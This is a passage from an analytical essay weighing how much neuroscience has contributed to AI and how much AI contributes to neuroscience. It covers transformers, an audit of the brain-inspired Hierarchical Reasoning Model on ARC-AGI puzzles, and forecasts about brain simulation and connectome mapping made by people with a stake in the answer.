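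A transformer connects each position directly to the others it has access to, so the error doesn't have to pass through the steps between them. It handles word order by adding a code for each position. This solved an engineering problem by abandoning the way brains keep track of time, through activity that changes from moment to moment. The essay gives the example of ChatGPT, which couldn't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran code.

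Advocates of NeuroAI give a different history. The 2026 workshop paper lists the transformer's attention mechanism among the advances that came from neuroscience, citing a 1985 experiment on selective attention in the visual cortex. The 2022 paper said only that attention had "loosely inspired" such networks. Hassabis and colleagues give a better example, networks that examine one part of an image at a time, as people do when their attention shifts. But a transformer's attention scores the relationship between pairs of words, which isn't what most neuroscientists mean by the term, so the shared name is weak evidence of shared ideas.

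The transformer may not last, and its high energy use has already led some engineers back to recurrent designs. According to the essay, these designs often don't resemble real neural circuits either, because a digital computer can easily perform operations that would be awkward for neurons.

### Theory before data

Gershman argues that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience because researchers need a theory before they can find a principle in recordings of neurons. Neuroscientists have borrowed several tools that were developed without observing neurons. They used information theory from engineering to explain efficient coding in the senses, the mathematics of waves to describe how vision handles coarse and fine patterns, and statistical physics to explain memory.

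Gershman sees a dilemma for people who want AI to copy the brain. If they borrow only loosely, "inspired by the brain" means very little. If they borrow details, they need a theory to know which ones matter. His accounts of convolution and temporal-difference learning fit this view, since in each case an idea from outside physiology made the method work.

By this argument, theory has to come first, but researchers can still use brain data to choose between theories, as in the synapse experiments behind elastic weight consolidation. Gershman similarly thinks resemblance to the brain can serve as an extra test when existing AI benchmarks can't separate competing algorithms. He also sees biology as a useful guide to saving energy.

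If he is right, larger collections of brain data won't produce new algorithms by themselves. The workshop paper claims that connectomes and better recordings now allow researchers to extract specific algorithms from brains for the first time, but it also accepts that a connectome alone doesn't explain behaviour. Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system, for example, needed a task to train on as well as the wiring.

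### An audit of a brain-inspired model

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has two connected parts, a slow planner and a fast worker, which the company said were inspired by how the brain processes information at several speeds. With only 27 million weights, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid. The paper drew millions of views online.

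*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks in tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles. The testers considered this impressive for a model of its size. They then replaced its two parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The score on the public puzzles fell by only about five points, although nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of that gap.

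Most of the performance came from having the model revise its own answer several times, feeding each version back in. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The model also needs a code number for each puzzle, and it must have seen that number in training, so it can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without further training.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two more studies that found the hierarchy was not the main source of the model's performance. The paper therefore treats the model's two parts as one, and its improved version of the model raised accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

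ARC Prize compares the loop to the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine learning design, though a defender could still credit the brain because the loop resembles the feedback connections of the cortex. One audit can't settle how often brain-inspired features work, but it shows how easily people can credit a model's success to the wrong feature, and few successful models are checked this way.

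### What AI can do for neuroscience, and how fast

Predicting machine learning's influence on neuroscience takes less guesswork, because much of that influence has already happened. Neuroscientists use machine learning to trace neurons, decode speech and predict activity. They also get many of their theories from it. Marblestone told Patel that the best theories in computational neuroscience seem to have come largely from AI, with researchers finding a method that works and then asking whether the brain uses something like it.

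This habit can mislead researchers. Marblestone mentions the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who argues in *The Brain from Inside Out* that concepts from psychology and AI are inventions that may not match how the brain divides up its work. He thinks researchers should start with the brain and develop new terms. Marblestone would fund both approaches, including detailed simulations of a worm or a young zebrafish that don't assume any theory from AI. The grid-cell networks are a good reason to take Buzsáki seriously, since the pattern modellers found in them came from the modellers' own choices.

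AI agents can already analyse data and suggest hypotheses, and they will probably get much better at both. Collecting data from brains is harder to speed up. Mice need time to learn and to forget, imaging even a small block of cortex takes months, and few people have electrodes in their brains, which limits direct recording from humans. Suppose a project takes twelve months, seven for work with animals and five for analysis and writing. If AI does the analysis and writing instantly, the project still takes seven months, so research goes only 1.7 times as fast.

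Researchers can use AI to ease some of these limits by choosing more informative experiments or trying them first on a digital twin. But they still need real experiments to check whether the twin is right. AI will therefore probably help neuroscience a great deal, but more slowly than it helps mathematics or software, where a computer can check the work.

The essay in The Transmitter predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, and that AI "may have more to offer neuroscience than the other way around". It suggests that neuroscience may come to depend on AI while AI develops without further help from brain research, as von Neumann's computers did after drawing partly on the 1943 model of the neuron.

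Neuroscience already depends more on machine learning than machine learning does on neuroscience. Connectome mapping would almost stop without machine learning, whereas most work at AI companies would continue unchanged without neuroscience. The workshop paper arguing that AI needs neuroscience acknowledges that three of its authors used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help draft it.

### Forecasts, and who makes them

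The most detailed forecasts come from Zador and colleagues' workshop paper. They think a coarse simulation of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons is feasible within five years, and they expect one based on a primate connectome in about ten years and one of the whole human brain in about twenty. They also set a goal of building a machine within 10 to 20 years that matches today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt. They warn that five-year forecasts in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic and longer ones too cautious. They don't predict when current AI methods will reach their limits, but they say new designs will be needed whether that happens in three years or fifteen.

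Marblestone tentatively expects world-transforming AI to arrive in roughly ten years, and thinks brain maps will matter little if it arrives within a few. He cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that the first complete map of a mouse brain's connections, or connectome, would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a project of his organisation, hopes to reduce that to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so mapping one would cost about $20 billion at $20 million per mouse brain. He suggests starting with a mouse brain, the human steering system and the brains of a few other mammals, which would cost hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars.

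All these forecasters have a stake in the answer. The workshop group wants funding for NeuroAI, and Marblestone's organisation develops brain-mapping technology. There seems to be no forecast on this question from people without a stake in it.

Neuroscience can give AI important new ideas only if current AI methods stall or become too expensive, and brain research produces usable principles before AI researchers find their own replacements. This becomes less likely each year that AI improves without such help. Neuroscientists can benefit from AI without any of this happening, so over the next decade or two AI will probably do more for neuroscience than neuroscience does for AI. The most plausible exceptions are energy use, continual learning and the study of innate drives for AI safety.
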